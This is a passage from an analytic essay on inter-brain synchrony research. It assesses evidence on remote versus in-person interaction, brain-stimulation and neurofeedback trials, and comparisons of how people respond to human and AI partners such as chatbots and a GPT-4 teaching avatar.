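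A later study, *Investigating Face Processing in Online Interactions via UK-US Hyperscanning using fNIRS* (Hakim, Noah and colleagues, 2025), connected 20 pairs over Zoom, with one partner in Britain and the other in the United States. Participants looked in silence at either a live video of their partner or a still photograph. The researchers expected more synchrony with the live video but did not find it. A silent face on a video call may provide little to synchronise with, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. With 20 pairs, an effect as large as the in-person advantage in the texting study would reach significance only about half the time.

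Delay also makes it harder to respond to a partner. Lai and colleagues added delays of 0 to 600 milliseconds to their video link. Synchrony stayed above the level of the mistimed recordings with up to 300 milliseconds of added delay, but not with 450 or 600. Their equipment already had a delay of about 180 milliseconds, so the limit was between about 480 and 630 milliseconds in total. Some participants noticed the delay only at the longest setting.

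An ordinary call should be well within those limits, since Lai and colleagues cite audio delays of 30 to 70 milliseconds for platforms such as Zoom. They also cite a study in which people left 487 milliseconds between turns on Zoom and 135 in person. People on Zoom evidently wait much longer than the audio delay requires.

Lai and colleagues' analysis of delay has a serious weakness. With six conditions and 11 pairs, the statistic they used to compare conditions can't exceed 65, but they report 220 for the alpha rhythm. They must have counted many electrode combinations from the same few people as separate observations, which makes chance differences look reliable. Even so, their test found no significant difference between face-to-face talk and video with short delays, so the difference was small, at least in these 11 pairs.

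Long delays could also lower the synchrony score without weakening the interaction. If a word reaches the listener half a second after the speaker says it, the listener's brain responds to it half a second later than it would in person. When researchers compare the two recordings at the same moment, the listener's response will be out of step with the speaker's, however closely the listener is following.

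Turn-taking also changes on Zoom, where Balters and colleagues found fewer changes of speaker. This matters for fNIRS because alternating turns can themselves produce a regular pattern in both brains. Suppose two friends talk in 12-second turns in person, a 24-second cycle, and in 16-second turns on Zoom, a 32-second cycle. A researcher who examines only cycles of 22 to 26 seconds would find synchrony in person and much less on Zoom, even though the friends alternated just as regularly in both conversations. A shift like this could help explain why results differ so much between frequency bands.

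**Muscle activity** mostly affects comparisons with texting. Electrical signals from the face and jaw muscles used in talking overlap with the beta rhythm. *Generation WhatsApp* removed signals that looked like muscle activity, but such cleaning is rarely perfect. In a sample of 18 pairs, moments when mother and child both smiled or laughed lasted 1.9 seconds on average in person and 0.6 seconds during texting. Smiling together activates the same muscles in both people at the same time. Pairs whose shared smiles and laughs lasted longer in person also gained slightly more synchrony from meeting in person.

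Mothers and children also exchanged far more words when they talked than when they typed. The researchers argue that neither muscle activity nor the amount of communication explains their result, because word count was unrelated to synchrony. They tested this in only 17 pairs, though, so a correlation had to reach about 0.48 to be significant, and the test would probably have missed a moderate one.

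Neither explanation works as well for the 2022 comparison with video, since mothers and children talked in both conditions.

The effect of **novelty** is harder to judge. Parents and adolescents are used to texting, and Lai's student participants were used to video calls. But discussing a set topic from adjacent rooms while wearing EEG caps is unfamiliar to most families. If unfamiliarity lowers synchrony, the gap between remote and in-person conversation should shrink as the same pairs use the set-up over several weeks.

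### How secure is the in-person advantage?

There is little evidence on this question. Vorreuther, Brouwer and Vukelić (2026), in *Reviewing digital collaborative interactions with multimodal hyperscanning through an ever-growing database*, looked for studies that recorded people working together through digital technology. They found 45 studies with 75 experimental conditions, but only eight comparisons of a digital set-up with a non-digital one. Some of the 45 studies recorded heartbeat, sweating or eye movements instead of brain activity.

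Many of the experiments also only imitated distance. In 17 set-ups, the partners sat in the same room with a barrier between them or with their backs to each other. This stops them from seeing each other, but it can't show what changes when one of them is somewhere else. Another review, *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling* (2025), looked for studies that varied the surroundings in any way, including noise, music, distance and virtual reality, and found seven.

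Vorreuther and colleagues included only healthy adults, so they left out both studies of mothers and their children. Adding those two and the more recent or silent experiments by Zhao, Wu and Lai brings the total to about 13 comparisons. These differ in instruments, tasks, frequency bands and kinds of relationship, so they can't yet be sensibly combined into a single estimate.

The evidence that people can synchronise without being in the same room is about as strong as the evidence for synchrony itself. Different laboratories have found synchrony during texting, gaming and video calls, using the same kinds of baseline as in-person studies. These findings are enough to reject the strict version of the third premise, which says that partners must share a room. A therapist or tutor on a video call could still synchronise with a client or pupil, and one EEG study of therapy found similar synchrony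 in person and by video.

Mothers and adolescents probably synchronize modestly more in person in the beta rhythm, since both of the larger studies found this. Adults may also synchronize more in person during emotional conversations, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 36 pairs, which found more coherence on Zoom in its other two tasks. When Wu and colleagues averaged their results across couples and friends, synchrony was higher by video in one frequency band and the same for both media in the other.

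None of these comparisons isolates co-presence as the cause. To do that, researchers would have to keep the screen, camera and delay the same and change only whether the partner was in the same room. Zhao and colleagues kept both people at the same table but changed how they saw each other, and still found a difference. Better cameras and screens might therefore recover some of what people lose on video calls.

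## Does synchrony cause learning, healing and bonding, or only accompany them?

The fourth premise of the irreplaceability argument is that synchrony produces the benefit, whether learning, recovery or attachment. If synchrony plays no part in what a child gains from a tutor, the argument fails even if interacting makes the two synchronise. Many studies have found that synchrony and good outcomes go together, though some have found the reverse. Experiments that change synchrony on purpose are fewer and mostly small, and their results conflict.

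### Predicting, causing and constituting

Someone who couldn't see the pavement could guess whether it was wet by counting open umbrellas. But closing the umbrellas wouldn't dry the pavement, because rain both wets it and leads people to open umbrellas.

Synchrony may predict learning only because attention affects both. If, for example, attention correlates at 0.6 with synchrony and at 0.5 with test scores, and synchrony and scores have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A researcher who recorded only brains and scores would see a respectable correlation, but a device that raised synchrony without raising attention would not change the scores.

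Synchrony could also be part of the outcome rather than a cause of it, as singing in time is part of what it means for a choir to sing together. If feeling understood by a therapist consisted partly in two brains matching, a machine could not provide it, whatever the experiments on causes found. But researchers measure learning with tests, recovery with symptom questionnaires and attachment by watching how people behave, and a person can do well on all of these whatever is happening in somebody else's brain. Anyone who thinks synchrony is part of the benefit must therefore mean a benefit these measures leave out, such as the relationship itself.

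### Learning in a class, with a partner and alone

In the best-known classroom study, *Brain-to-brain synchrony tracks real-world dynamic group interactions in the classroom* (2017), Suzanne Dikker of New York University and her colleagues put EEG headsets on 12 high-school students during ordinary lessons over a semester. According to Technology Networks' *When People Connect, Their Brainwaves Align*, a republished press release, students whose brainwaves matched were more likely to say that they liked each other and the class. Their answers don't show whether they learned more.

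Bevilacqua and colleagues added quizzes in a 2019 follow-up with 12 students and their teacher. The students synchronised more with each other during videos than during lectures, and they remembered more from the videos. But how much each student remembered correlated with how close they felt to the teacher, not with synchrony.

*Learning with others* (De Felice, Di Ciò and colleagues, 2025) describes a more favourable result from Davidesco and colleagues, who recorded four students and their teacher together in a science class. Synchrony in the alpha rhythm predicted the students' scores on tests straight afterwards and a week later. Its rise and fall during the class also predicted which pieces of information the students retained. This second result is more informative because it compares moments within a lesson, so it can't be explained by some students being keener than others. Changes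 in attention during the lesson could still explain it.

Attention can produce a link between synchrony and learning even when no teacher is present. When Madsen and Parra (2022) recorded people watching educational videos alone, the similarity between their brain responses was related to how much they learned. Hamilton and colleagues interpret such similarity as a possible sign of attentiveness. A correlation between synchrony and test scores in a live lesson is therefore weak evidence that live contact caused the learning.

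De Felice and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences in 27 pairs. Each person studied facts about eight obscure items, such as exotic animals, at home until they knew them perfectly. In the laboratory, the partners took turns teaching each other in free conversation, sometimes with a barrier hiding their faces from each other. They took one test immediately afterwards and another a week later. The researchers recorded both brains with fNIRS and tracked gaze, speech, nodding and breathing.

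More synchrony was associated with better learning in some situations and worse learning in others. When partners looked at each other, better learning was associated with high synchrony in the temporo-parietal junction. When they both looked at the same object, better learning was associated with low synchrony there and in the right ventral premotor cortex, which helps coordinate actions. It was also associated with high synchrony in the left ventral premotor cortex, which is involved in language. De Felice and colleagues suggest that people take in new information in one state and check that they understand each other in another.

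In a separate analysis, the researchers found that the partners' brain activity was related in language areas of the left hemisphere, and that this link depended on who was speaking or teaching. The link remained after they controlled for nodding, gaze and breathing, but it is not evidence of how much anyone learned. The learning results need more caution because the researchers had made no firm prediction about eye contact or its interaction with synchrony. With several brain regions and two kinds of gaze, they could have found many different patterns, so the two-state model needs testing on new pairs.

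The study also does not show what causes what, as De Felice and colleagues say. Synchrony might encourage behaviour that helps people learn. Behaviour such as eye contact might produce synchrony and separately help learning, or motivation might drive all three. If eye contact itself helps learning, a tutor can look up from the page more often without anyone measuring brain activity.

### Therapists and clients

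The evidence from therapy is thinner. Sened and Shamay-Tsoory found that synchrony rose as symptoms fell, but only in a small group with test anxiety and in 21 clients with depression. Much of the wider case is indirect, because it relies on synchrony going with a stronger therapeutic alliance (the client's bond and shared purpose with the therapist) and a stronger alliance going with fewer symptoms.

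Synchrony can correlate with alliance, and alliance with improvement, without synchrony correlating with improvement. If synchrony correlates with alliance at 0.4 and alliance correlates with improvement at 0.3, the correlation between synchrony and improvement could lie anywhere between −0.75 and 0.99. Finding it requires a study that measures synchrony and improvement in the same clients.

Hinrichs, Senatore and colleagues, in *Asymmetry and Reciprocity in Hyperscanning Psychotherapy*, object to using synchrony as a marker of successful therapy. They distinguish synchronised actions, in which people do the same thing at the same time, from coordinated ones, in which people do different things towards a shared goal. For example, two basketball players coordinate to score when one passes while the other runs. Therapy is mostly coordinated, since one person talks while the other listens. Yet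 researchers treat similar brain activity as a sign of both, and they usually pool cases where two signals rise at the same time and cases where one rises as the other falls. They can therefore infer little from a high score about what the two people were doing.

Hinrichs and colleagues also imagine a therapist and a patient who both report that they are building a shared understanding of the patient's life, although their brain activity is not synchronized on average. If synchrony were the real basis of the alliance, we would have to trust the recording over both of their reports. Hinrichs and colleagues think brain activity is one element in the process and should not be given more weight than the others. This is a good argument against the idea that synchrony constitutes the alliance. It is a weaker argument against a causal claim, because synchrony could help most patients without being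 necessary for each of them.

### Mothers and their children

The longest study of synchrony in early care measured it in behaviour. In *Synchronous caregiving from birth to adulthood tunes humans' social brain* (2021), Ulmer Yaniv, Feldman and colleagues followed three groups from birth into young adulthood: premature babies whose mothers had held them skin to skin in hospital, premature babies who had been in incubators without that contact, and babies born at full term. The researchers observed mothers and children together at several ages and scored how well they coordinated.

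Pairs who had early contact were better coordinated right up to adulthood. In young adults with a history of better coordination, fMRI showed that the amygdala and insula, two regions important for empathy, responded more distinctly to other people's different emotions.

The line of research that Greenberg's column relies on is good evidence that early contact with a caregiver matters. But the researchers scored the coordination of behaviour and scanned each young adult alone, so they never recorded a mother and child's brains together. Skin-to-skin contact also gives a baby warmth, touch and the sound of a heartbeat, any of which might help. The researchers matched the two groups of premature babies rather than assigning them to the two kinds of care at random, so other differences between the families could have contributed.

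Schwartz, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Social interactions between attachment partners increase inter-brain plasticity*, recorded EEG from 55 mothers and their adolescent children, who rested in the same room before and after a pleasant conversation. Synchrony between frontal and temporal areas was higher after the conversation. The increase was linked to how well their behaviour had matched while they talked, and to a rise in oxytocin.

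In this experiment, the extra synchrony appeared after the conversation. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that many such conversations might gradually shape a child's brain, but they observed only a short-term change after one conversation. Two people may also keep thinking about what they have just discussed while they rest, which could raise synchrony without any lasting change in either brain.

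### When more synchrony is a bad sign

Some better relationships have less synchrony, which we would not expect if synchrony were what makes relationships good. Learning and the Brain describes a study in which insecurely attached mothers showed more synchrony with their children than securely attached mothers did. The press release suggested that the extra synchrony might be "a neural compensation mechanism" for poorer attunement in other respects.

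Research on autism contains similar cases. *A Systematic Review of Inter-Brain Synchrony and Psychological Conditions* (2025) covers 30 studies and finds that synchrony is generally lower in autism, anxiety and depression. But pairs of adults with many autistic traits had more synchrony in some brain regions, even though their behaviour was atypical. Autistic children synchronised more with an adult than other children did when they imitated meaningful gestures, and less when the gestures were meaningless. In another study, autistic children and their parents synchronised as much as other families did, largely because the parents adapted to the child's rhythm.

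Stress raised synchrony in some of the studies and lowered it in others, depending on the situation and on how close the two people were. High synchrony may therefore mean that an interaction is going smoothly or that people are working hard to keep it going. The piano duets support this reading, because synchrony rose when one pianist deliberately played out of time.

Desynchronisation may also be useful. A client in a panic gains little from a therapist who panics too. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that tension and disconnection are important for change in therapy, as long as the two people reconnect. De Felice and colleagues cite a suggestion that eye contact can briefly interrupt shared attention, which lets each person add something of their own to a conversation. A session with a useful break and repair can have the same average synchrony score as one with moderate synchrony throughout.

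### Stimulating two brains at once

Several teams have now run the kind of test that Novembre and Iannetti call for in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*. Most trials use transcranial alternating current stimulation, in which electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current that reverses direction several times a second, to try to draw the brain's own rhythm into step with it. Researchers can stimulate two people at once with currents that rise and fall together (in phase) or with one rising as the other falls (anti-phase). In a sham condition, they switch the current off soon after it starts, so that people feel the same initial tingle.

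In *Dual brain stimulation enhances interpersonal learning through spontaneous movement synchrony*, Pan, Novembre and colleagues (2020) tested this in singing lessons. Four trained singers each taught six beginners, making 24 pairs, all women. Each beginner learned three songs, one with in-phase stimulation, one with anti-phase and one with sham. The current ran over the left inferior frontal cortex at 6 cycles a second for half the pairs and at 10 for the rest. Six music students who didn't know the purpose of the study then rated recordings of the beginners singing alone.

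With 6-cycle in-phase stimulation, the beginners sang more in tune, averaging 4.17 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.46 after sham stimulation. Teacher and learner also moved more in time with each other, which accounted for part of the improvement. Pan and colleagues had predicted the gain in intonation from earlier recordings. Ratings for melody, rhythm, lyrics, emotion and overall performance didn't change.

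Pan and colleagues conclude that synchrony between brains is sufficient to improve learning. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't record brain activity during the lessons and so don't know whether the electrical stimulation synchronised the brains. Only 12 pairs received the effective frequency, and the researchers report an improvement relative to sham stimulation, which delivers almost no current. Anti-phase stimulation is a better control because it gives each brain the same amount of current and changes only the timing between them.

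*Interpersonal neural synchrony and mental disorders*, a 2024 review, lists seven stimulation trials, including this one.

| Task | Pairs | Stimulation | Synchrony between brains | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping fingers together | 30 | Alternating current at 2, 10 or 20 cycles a second, in phase or anti-phase | Not reported | Better timing at 20 cycles in phase than anti-phase |
| Learning a song | 24 | Alternating current at 6 or 10 cycles, in phase or anti-phase | Not reported | Better intonation at 6 cycles in phase than with sham |
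| Drumming together | 38 | Alternating current, both at 6 cycles, or one at 5 and the other at 7 | Not reported | Worse timing than with sham in both cases |
| Inventing a shared code | 27 | Alternating current at 40 cycles in phase | Not reported | No more people succeeded, but those who did were more accurate than with sham |
| Communicating with new symbols | 70 | Alternating current at 40 cycles, in phase or anti-phase, before the task | Higher in phase than anti-phase or sham | More accurate in phase than anti-phase or sham |
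| Coordination game | 62 | Alternating current at 20 cycles, or direct current | Higher after alternating current | More wins than at the start with either current, but not with sham |
| Conversation | 30 | Direct current to the woman only | Lower than with sham | Less emotional empathy, no change in what people said or did |

The trial with 70 pairs is the strongest of the seven. It is the only one in which researchers changed the timing of the currents, confirmed that synchrony rose, and found better communication than with either anti-phase or sham stimulation.

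Most of the other experiments leave open whether synchrony caused the effect. In the coordination game, pairs who received direct current also won more often, although they had less synchrony than pairs who received alternating current. The gains from alternating current lasted longer, so synchrony may have contributed. In the conversation trial, the current changed one woman's brain, which could have reduced her empathy directly and lowered synchrony as a side effect.

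In *Hyper-Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation*, Szymanski, Müller and colleagues (2017) asked 38 pairs of women to drum together at a set pace. They expected matching currents to help, but the drummers kept worse time with both matching and mismatched currents than with sham stimulation. The current itself may have disturbed their drumming.

The trials share two further problems. Anti-phase currents stay half a cycle apart, and the phase-locking value, which many EEG studies use to measure synchrony, would score that constant difference as perfect synchrony. So when in-phase stimulation works and anti-phase doesn't, the result suggests that a particular timing matters, not synchrony as those studies measure it. The currents also alternate 2 to 40 times a second, while most fNIRS studies examine changes that take several seconds or longer. Better singing after stimulation at 6 cycles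 a second is therefore weak evidence about the slow synchrony that researchers have recorded between mothers and children or between therapists and clients.

Researchers disagree about how synchrony between brains could cause anything. Pan and colleagues point out that neurons are more excitable at some moments of a brain rhythm than at others. If a teacher's and a learner's rhythms line up, what the teacher sings may arrive when the learner's brain is most ready to process it. But the learner's rhythm only needs to line up with the sound, so the teacher's brain would matter because it controls the timing of the voice.

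*Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* rejects the causal view, because synchrony in its simulations hardly depended on whether two people saw the same image. It argues that such an insensitive signal could not coordinate people's understanding, so synchrony must be a result of shared thinking. This is a fair criticism of synchrony as a measure of understanding, but it doesn't rule out Pan and colleagues' mechanism, in which synchrony only improves the timing and the words or music carry the content.

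Two newer studies claim causal effects. *Sensory multi-brain stimulation enhances dyadic cooperative behavior* (2025) reports that sensory stimulation at 16 and 40 cycles a second increased synchrony in pairs and improved their performance on a cooperative task. Because an outside signal drove both brains (entrainment), even a real benefit would not show that people have to produce the synchrony themselves.

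The other, a preprint called *Hyper-tACS-induced interbrain synchronization in the frontal cortex improves romantic relationships*, describes six consecutive days of stimulation for couples. Synchrony in the prefrontal cortex rose, but the couples were no more satisfied with their relationships. A year later, fewer of these couples had broken up than of those given sham stimulation. The researchers call this a delayed effect, but many other things happen to a couple in a year. Because the expected gain in satisfaction did not appear, the breakup result needs to be tested in a second trial that names breakups as an outcome in advance.

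*Beyond correlation versus causation* (2021), a reply to Novembre and Iannetti, argued that the field also needs explanations. Even a clear success in the trials would leave open whether the currents worked by aligning two brains, by making two people move together, or by changing each brain separately.

### Training pairs to synchronise

Neurofeedback lets people try to change synchrony themselves. A computer calculates synchrony from live brain recordings and turns the result into something the pair can see or hear, such as a light that brightens as synchrony rises. The pair then try to make the light brighter. Researchers give a control group feedback unrelated to their own brain activity.

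The largest study shows why the control group is essential. Dikker and colleagues invited museum and festival visitors into a dome called the Mutual Wave Machine, which turned the match between two people's EEG into patterns of light. Across 784 pairs, synchrony rose in the second half of the session only when people knew the lights were supposed to show it, and it rose even when the lights were random. People seem to have engaged more because they believed they were connecting. In an experiment with 25 pairs, synchrony rose above its resting level whether the feedback was real, flattering or inverted to reward being out of sync.

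According to the press release on Dikker's research, her team has designed interventions that boost synchrony. The results from the dome suggest that an intervention can boost synchrony even when its feedback isn't real.

In *Promoting Social Connectedness Through Interbrain Neurofeedback*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 57 pairs of strangers to real or sham neurofeedback. In six 100-second rounds, the partners tried to push two brain-shaped icons together with their minds. Feelings of connection rose significantly among pairs given real feedback but not among those given sham feedback.

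The two groups also experienced the game differently. The sham icons followed random numbers, which kept them further apart than the real ones, and pairs with real feedback felt much more in control. People who succeed at something together tend to like each other better, and Cheng and colleagues' own analysis linked synchrony to connection through this feeling of joint control. In a separate comparison of the recorded brain signals, synchrony was higher with real feedback at only one of 30 frequencies after correction, and that frequency was in the beta range, which muscle activity can easily contaminate.

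Francis, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping inter-brain plasticity*, used a better sham. They analysed 44 pairs of strangers, mostly women, who came for three sessions within a week. In each session, the pairs spent 20 minutes trying to make a cartoon fish swim faster without talking or using body language. For half of them, the fish's speed followed the fNIRS coherence between the partners' inferior frontal gyri. For the rest, it followed a recording of a different pair, so both groups saw a fish that sped up and slowed down realistically.

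Francis and colleagues had predicted that synchrony would rise gradually over the three sessions. It didn't differ between the groups in the first two sessions but was higher with real feedback in the third (p = 0.008). They suggest that the pairs needed several days and nights of sleep to learn the skill. To check the result, they compared the third session with the average of the first two, and found that a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But they chose that comparison because it matched the pattern they had already seen, which makes the check easier to pass. There was no fourth session to test whether the gain lasted.

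The effect on feelings was also modest. On a scale from 0 to 10, pairs with real feedback gained an estimated 0.46 points from one questionnaire to the next, compared with 0.18 for the sham group. Participants with real feedback grew more interested in getting to know their partner and felt they understood their partner better. The two groups did not differ significantly on the most direct question, how connected they felt to their partner (p = 0.55).

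The groups didn't differ in how much control they felt over the fish, so shared success is a less likely explanation than in Cheng's experiment. Random assignment also gives some reason to think the training caused both changes. It doesn't show that one change caused the other, because Francis and colleagues tested the link between synchrony and connection only within the group that had real feedback. They didn't ask people how they had tried to move the fish, and they acknowledge that the synchrony might have arisen spontaneously. When the fish stopped moving at the end of the last session, the trained pairs were no more synchronised than at the start of the first.

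### Synchronised mice

Animal experiments can control brain activity far more precisely. Researchers had already recorded related activity in the prefrontal cortex of interacting mice. In *Wireless multilateral devices for optogenetic studies of individual and social behaviors* (2021), Yang and colleagues produced it themselves. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, and fitted mice with small wireless devices that delivered light to the prefrontal cortex. Mice that received synchronised stimulation interacted more with each other than mice whose stimulation was out of step. By choosing which animals to synchronise, the researchers could make two members of a group favour each other.

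The mouse experiment is the clearest evidence that synchrony can influence social behaviour. The mice didn't know what the lights were meant to do, so belief can't explain the result, though it may explain those from the Mutual Wave Machine. But the mice only spent more time together, which is very different from learning to read or recovering from trauma. And because a transmitter produced the synchrony, the experiment doesn't show that only a partner's brain can have this effect.

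No experiment in people has yet tested whether raising synchrony makes psychotherapy more effective or a young child's attachment more secure. Dikker and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, have a $4 million grant from a US government health research agency to begin testing synchrony in clinical settings.

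## Can a person's brain synchronise with a machine?

The third premise also requires the partner to be human, which is true by definition because a machine has no brain to record. An inter-subject correlation with a chatbot is undefined, not zero, because the formula divides each signal by its standard deviation, and the chatbot's signal would be a flat line with a standard deviation of zero. The correlation between a reader and a novel is undefined for the same reason, but that doesn't show that novels teach people nothing.

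Some writers use "synchrony" loosely enough to include machines. Mann, Walther and Platt, writing for a business audience, use "AI-Human Synchrony" to mean that AI systems learn from records of human behaviour and adjust to people's emotions. That may be important for customer service, but it isn't evidence about brain activity.

A fairer comparison between a human speaker and a machine looks at how closely the listener's brain follows the voice. In the earlier example, two brains each correlated with a sound at 0.5, and so with each other at 0.25. Suppose the sound is one person's voice, and a synthetic voice replaces it, speaking the same words in the same way. The 0.25 correlation no longer exists because there is no speaker's brain, but the listener's 0.5 correlation with the voice may not change. If learning happens in the listener's head, the listener's correlation is the relevant measure.

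Researchers can therefore compare how a person's brain responds to a human and to a machine. They can also test whether people who have interacted with a machine respond to later events as other people do. A third option is to treat the machine's internal activity as the missing second signal. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with small samples.

### Playing tennis and telling stories

In *Comparison of the Effects of Interaction with Intentional Agent and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghalavand, Hatami and colleagues (2024) had 50 young men play a tennis video game, once against the computer and once against another participant. Each session had ten cycles of one minute's play and 30 seconds' rest. The players wore fNIRS sensors with six channels over the front of the head. The researchers recorded both players during the human matches, so they could have calculated synchrony, but they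 report only how active each player's brain was.

After dropping five noisy recordings, the researchers compared the two opponents at each channel in four frequency bands, a total of 24 tests. Only one was significant (p = 0.0026), at a channel in the middle of the forehead, for fluctuations lasting about 51 to 102 seconds. As they acknowledge, it did not pass their correction for 24 tests, which required a p-value below about 0.002. If the opponent made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about 6% of the time. The deoxygenated signal also differed at the same place, but it comes from the same blood, so it adds little evidence.

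Ghalavand and colleagues suggest that the slow signal reflects a continuous sense of another person's presence. But one cycle of play and rest lasted 90 seconds, so its frequency falls inside that band. If people played harder or got more excited against one opponent, the difference would also appear in that band. The human opponent may also have been better or worse at tennis than the computer.

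Birgit Rauchbauer and colleagues drew a clearer contrast by using fMRI to record people's brain activity as they talked in real time with a person and with a robot that had a face. A press release republished by Medical Xpress as *Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant* (2019) reports that activity differed between the two conversations in regions involved in reward and in one that makes oxytocin. A caption in Lab Manager's *Speaking with a Robot Is Not as Pleasant* identifies the regions as the basal ganglia, the amygdalae and the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus produces oxytocin whether or not someone is bonding, so activity there doesn't show that the participants were forming a bond.

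Campaigners worry most about children. In *Young children’s anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 children aged five and six to make up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child told a story with Fluffo alone, with a parent alone, and finally with both. The researchers recorded activity in the children's prefrontal cortex with fNIRS and got usable data from 18 of them. They did not record the parents, so the experiment can't show whether the children synchronised more with a parent than with another partner.

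When children were alone with the chatbot Fluffo, those who believed more strongly that it could see and hear had more activity in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to think about other minds (r = 0.68). When a parent joined in, children with stronger beliefs had less activity there than those with weaker beliefs (r = −0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a child works hard to understand what the chatbot intends, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining it.

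That reading has two problems. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the average of all three, so a child who scored high alone with Fluffo would tend to score lower in another session, and the two correlations may reflect the same result.

The behavioural results were easier to interpret. Children took about four and a half times as many conversational turns per minute with a parent as with Fluffo. Yet when 19 of them named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose both partners and four chose the parent alone. Fluffo was a novelty, and it was slow because a researcher checked each reply before the character spoke it. A current voice model would answer much faster, so the gap in turns is weak evidence of how children would talk to one.

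### Is it the partner's behaviour or the label?

Most of these comparisons change two things together. A human partner behaves differently from a machine, and the participant also knows which is which. In an invented example, researchers measure activity in a region that responds to other people, and they vary separately who writes the replies and what they tell the participant:

| | Participant expects a human | Participant expects an AI |
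|---|---|---|
| A person writes the replies | 10 | 7 |
| An AI writes the replies | 9 | 6 |

The usual experiment compares the 10 with the 6, a gap of 4 points. Three of those points come from the label and only one from what the AI did, so a better chatbot could close the gap by at most one point.

The robot study already controlled for who chose the words. *Interpretable prediction of brain activity during conversations from multimodal behavioral signals*, which analyses recordings of 24 people from the project, reports that each participant had 24 one-minute conversations about pictures of fruit, half with a person and half with the robot. The participants thought they were guessing the message of an advertising campaign, and didn't know that the person they had been talking to was also controlling the robot. Because a person chose the replies in both cases, the difference in brain activity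 must have come from something else, such as the robot's face, voice and movements, or the participants' belief that it was a machine.

Metzgar's *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?*, a set of slides from Princeton University, reverses the design. Participants had 40 conversations of two and a half minutes each in an fMRI scanner. They believed that some partners were people called Sam and Casey and others were ChatGPT and Gemini. All the partners were in fact language models with the same instructions to pretend to be human.

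The first 15 participants rated the "human" conversations as better (3.04 against 2.82 on average) and felt more connected to the "human" partners (2.72 against 2.40). Some also described differences that can only have come from chance or expectation. For example, one thought the chatbots mostly summarised what they had heard, while the humans shared their own experiences. But the participants were no more polite to the supposed humans, asked them no more questions and talked to both for about the same time. Metzgar predicts more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds when people believe they are talking to a human, but the slides don't yet include the brain results.

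Labels can change how people behave. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people wrote shorter responses when they thought their partner was an AI, and felt less close to it, though closeness still grew over the conversation. The researchers put this down to lower motivation. If people try less hard with a machine, their brains may also respond less, and anyone reading the scans could mistake that lack of effort for a limit of the machine.

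A machine's behaviour still matters. *Beyond human-likeness*, an fMRI study in which 42 people watched robots and humans in a supposedly live game, finds that people's view of a robot's mind depends more on how social it seems than on how human it looks. It reports the same overall findings without the six participants who didn't believe the game was live, but six people are too few to show what disbelief does to the brain. Hedrih (2026) reports that the brain activity of female students in China also varied with how interactive they found a virtual character.

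Explaining the response by the label is awkward for the argument that synchrony makes humans irreplaceable. If people respond more to a machine because they think it is human, the response depends on their belief about their partner, and they can hold that belief without a second brain present.

### An AI warm-up before a human lecture

The strongest evidence that a machine can take a human's place in an experiment on neural alignment comes from teaching. Yingying Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 57 university students to three groups in *Scaffolding Human and AI Instruction*, published in *Neuron* in 2026. HKUST's *Can an AI ‘Warm-Up’ Match the Power of a Real Classroom?*, an article from the researchers' university in Hong Kong, describes the procedure:

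1. One group talked face to face with the human instructor for eight to ten minutes. Another talked for as long with an avatar that ran on GPT-4 and had the instructor's voice and appearance. The rest had no conversation.
2. The conversations covered introductions, the student's interests and how those interests related to the topic of the lecture.
3. All the students then watched the same 14-minute video lecture in an MRI scanner, and took tests of memory, understanding and their ability to apply the material.

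Both conversations improved learning and neural alignment during the lecture, especially in the default mode network. The two conversation groups' test results did not differ significantly.

That doesn't mean the human instructor and the avatar were equally effective. With about 19 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If the tests had a standard deviation of ten points and the human instructor truly raised scores by five points more than the avatar, the researchers would have missed the difference about two-thirds of the time.

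The researchers also found this alignment in scans taken during the lecture, not during the students' conversations with the avatar, so they have no evidence of what happened in anyone's brain while they talked. The scans therefore don't test the claim by Ping Li, who led the research, that short conversations can sync people as they interact, even when one side is an AI.

An experiment presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society shows how a teacher and students can align without meeting, a process called entrainment. The researchers scanned a teacher giving a 17-minute lecture, later scanned 26 students watching a video made from the recording, and compared the scans.

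The avatar replaced the human only in the warm-up, not in the lecture, and it used the instructor's face and voice. Students in both groups had therefore already met a version of the lecturer, which may have made the video easier to follow. They had also started thinking about why the topic might interest them. Adding a fourth group that read a personalised page connecting the topic to their interests would show whether the improvement required a conversation.

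Even with those doubts, the result counts against the third premise. Anyone who takes neural alignment as a sign of good teaching has to accept that ten minutes with a machine increased it. The students did feel less close to the avatar, and their gaze was less well aligned with the instructor's and with other students'. HKUST reports that shared gaze was linked to better learning through the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in language and social perception. Yet the avatar group did about as well on the tests. The researchers suggest that students relied more on social and visual cues with a human and more on deliberate processing of the content with the AI. If they are right, that also counts against the fifth premise, which rules out any other route to the benefit.

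The missing closeness could matter more over a term than over one lecture, or in settings where closeness is the main purpose. Fortune (2026) describes a four-week experiment with 12,365 French adults in which chatbot conversations seemed to go well but left people lonelier.

### What do speakers' and listeners' brains share?

If part of what two people's brains share in conversation is the meaning of the words, a machine that produces meaningful words might evoke the same response in a listener. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) provide a way to measure that part in *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*. They scanned 30 pairs of people in two linked fMRI scanners as they talked about ten topics. The partners couldn't see each other and pressed a button to hand over the turn.

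The researchers then used GPT-2, an early language model, as a measuring instrument. GPT-2 turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which reflects the word's meaning and the words that came before it. The researchers found the weights that best turned these numbers into one person's brain activity while that person was speaking. They applied the same weights to predict the activity of the partner, who was listening:

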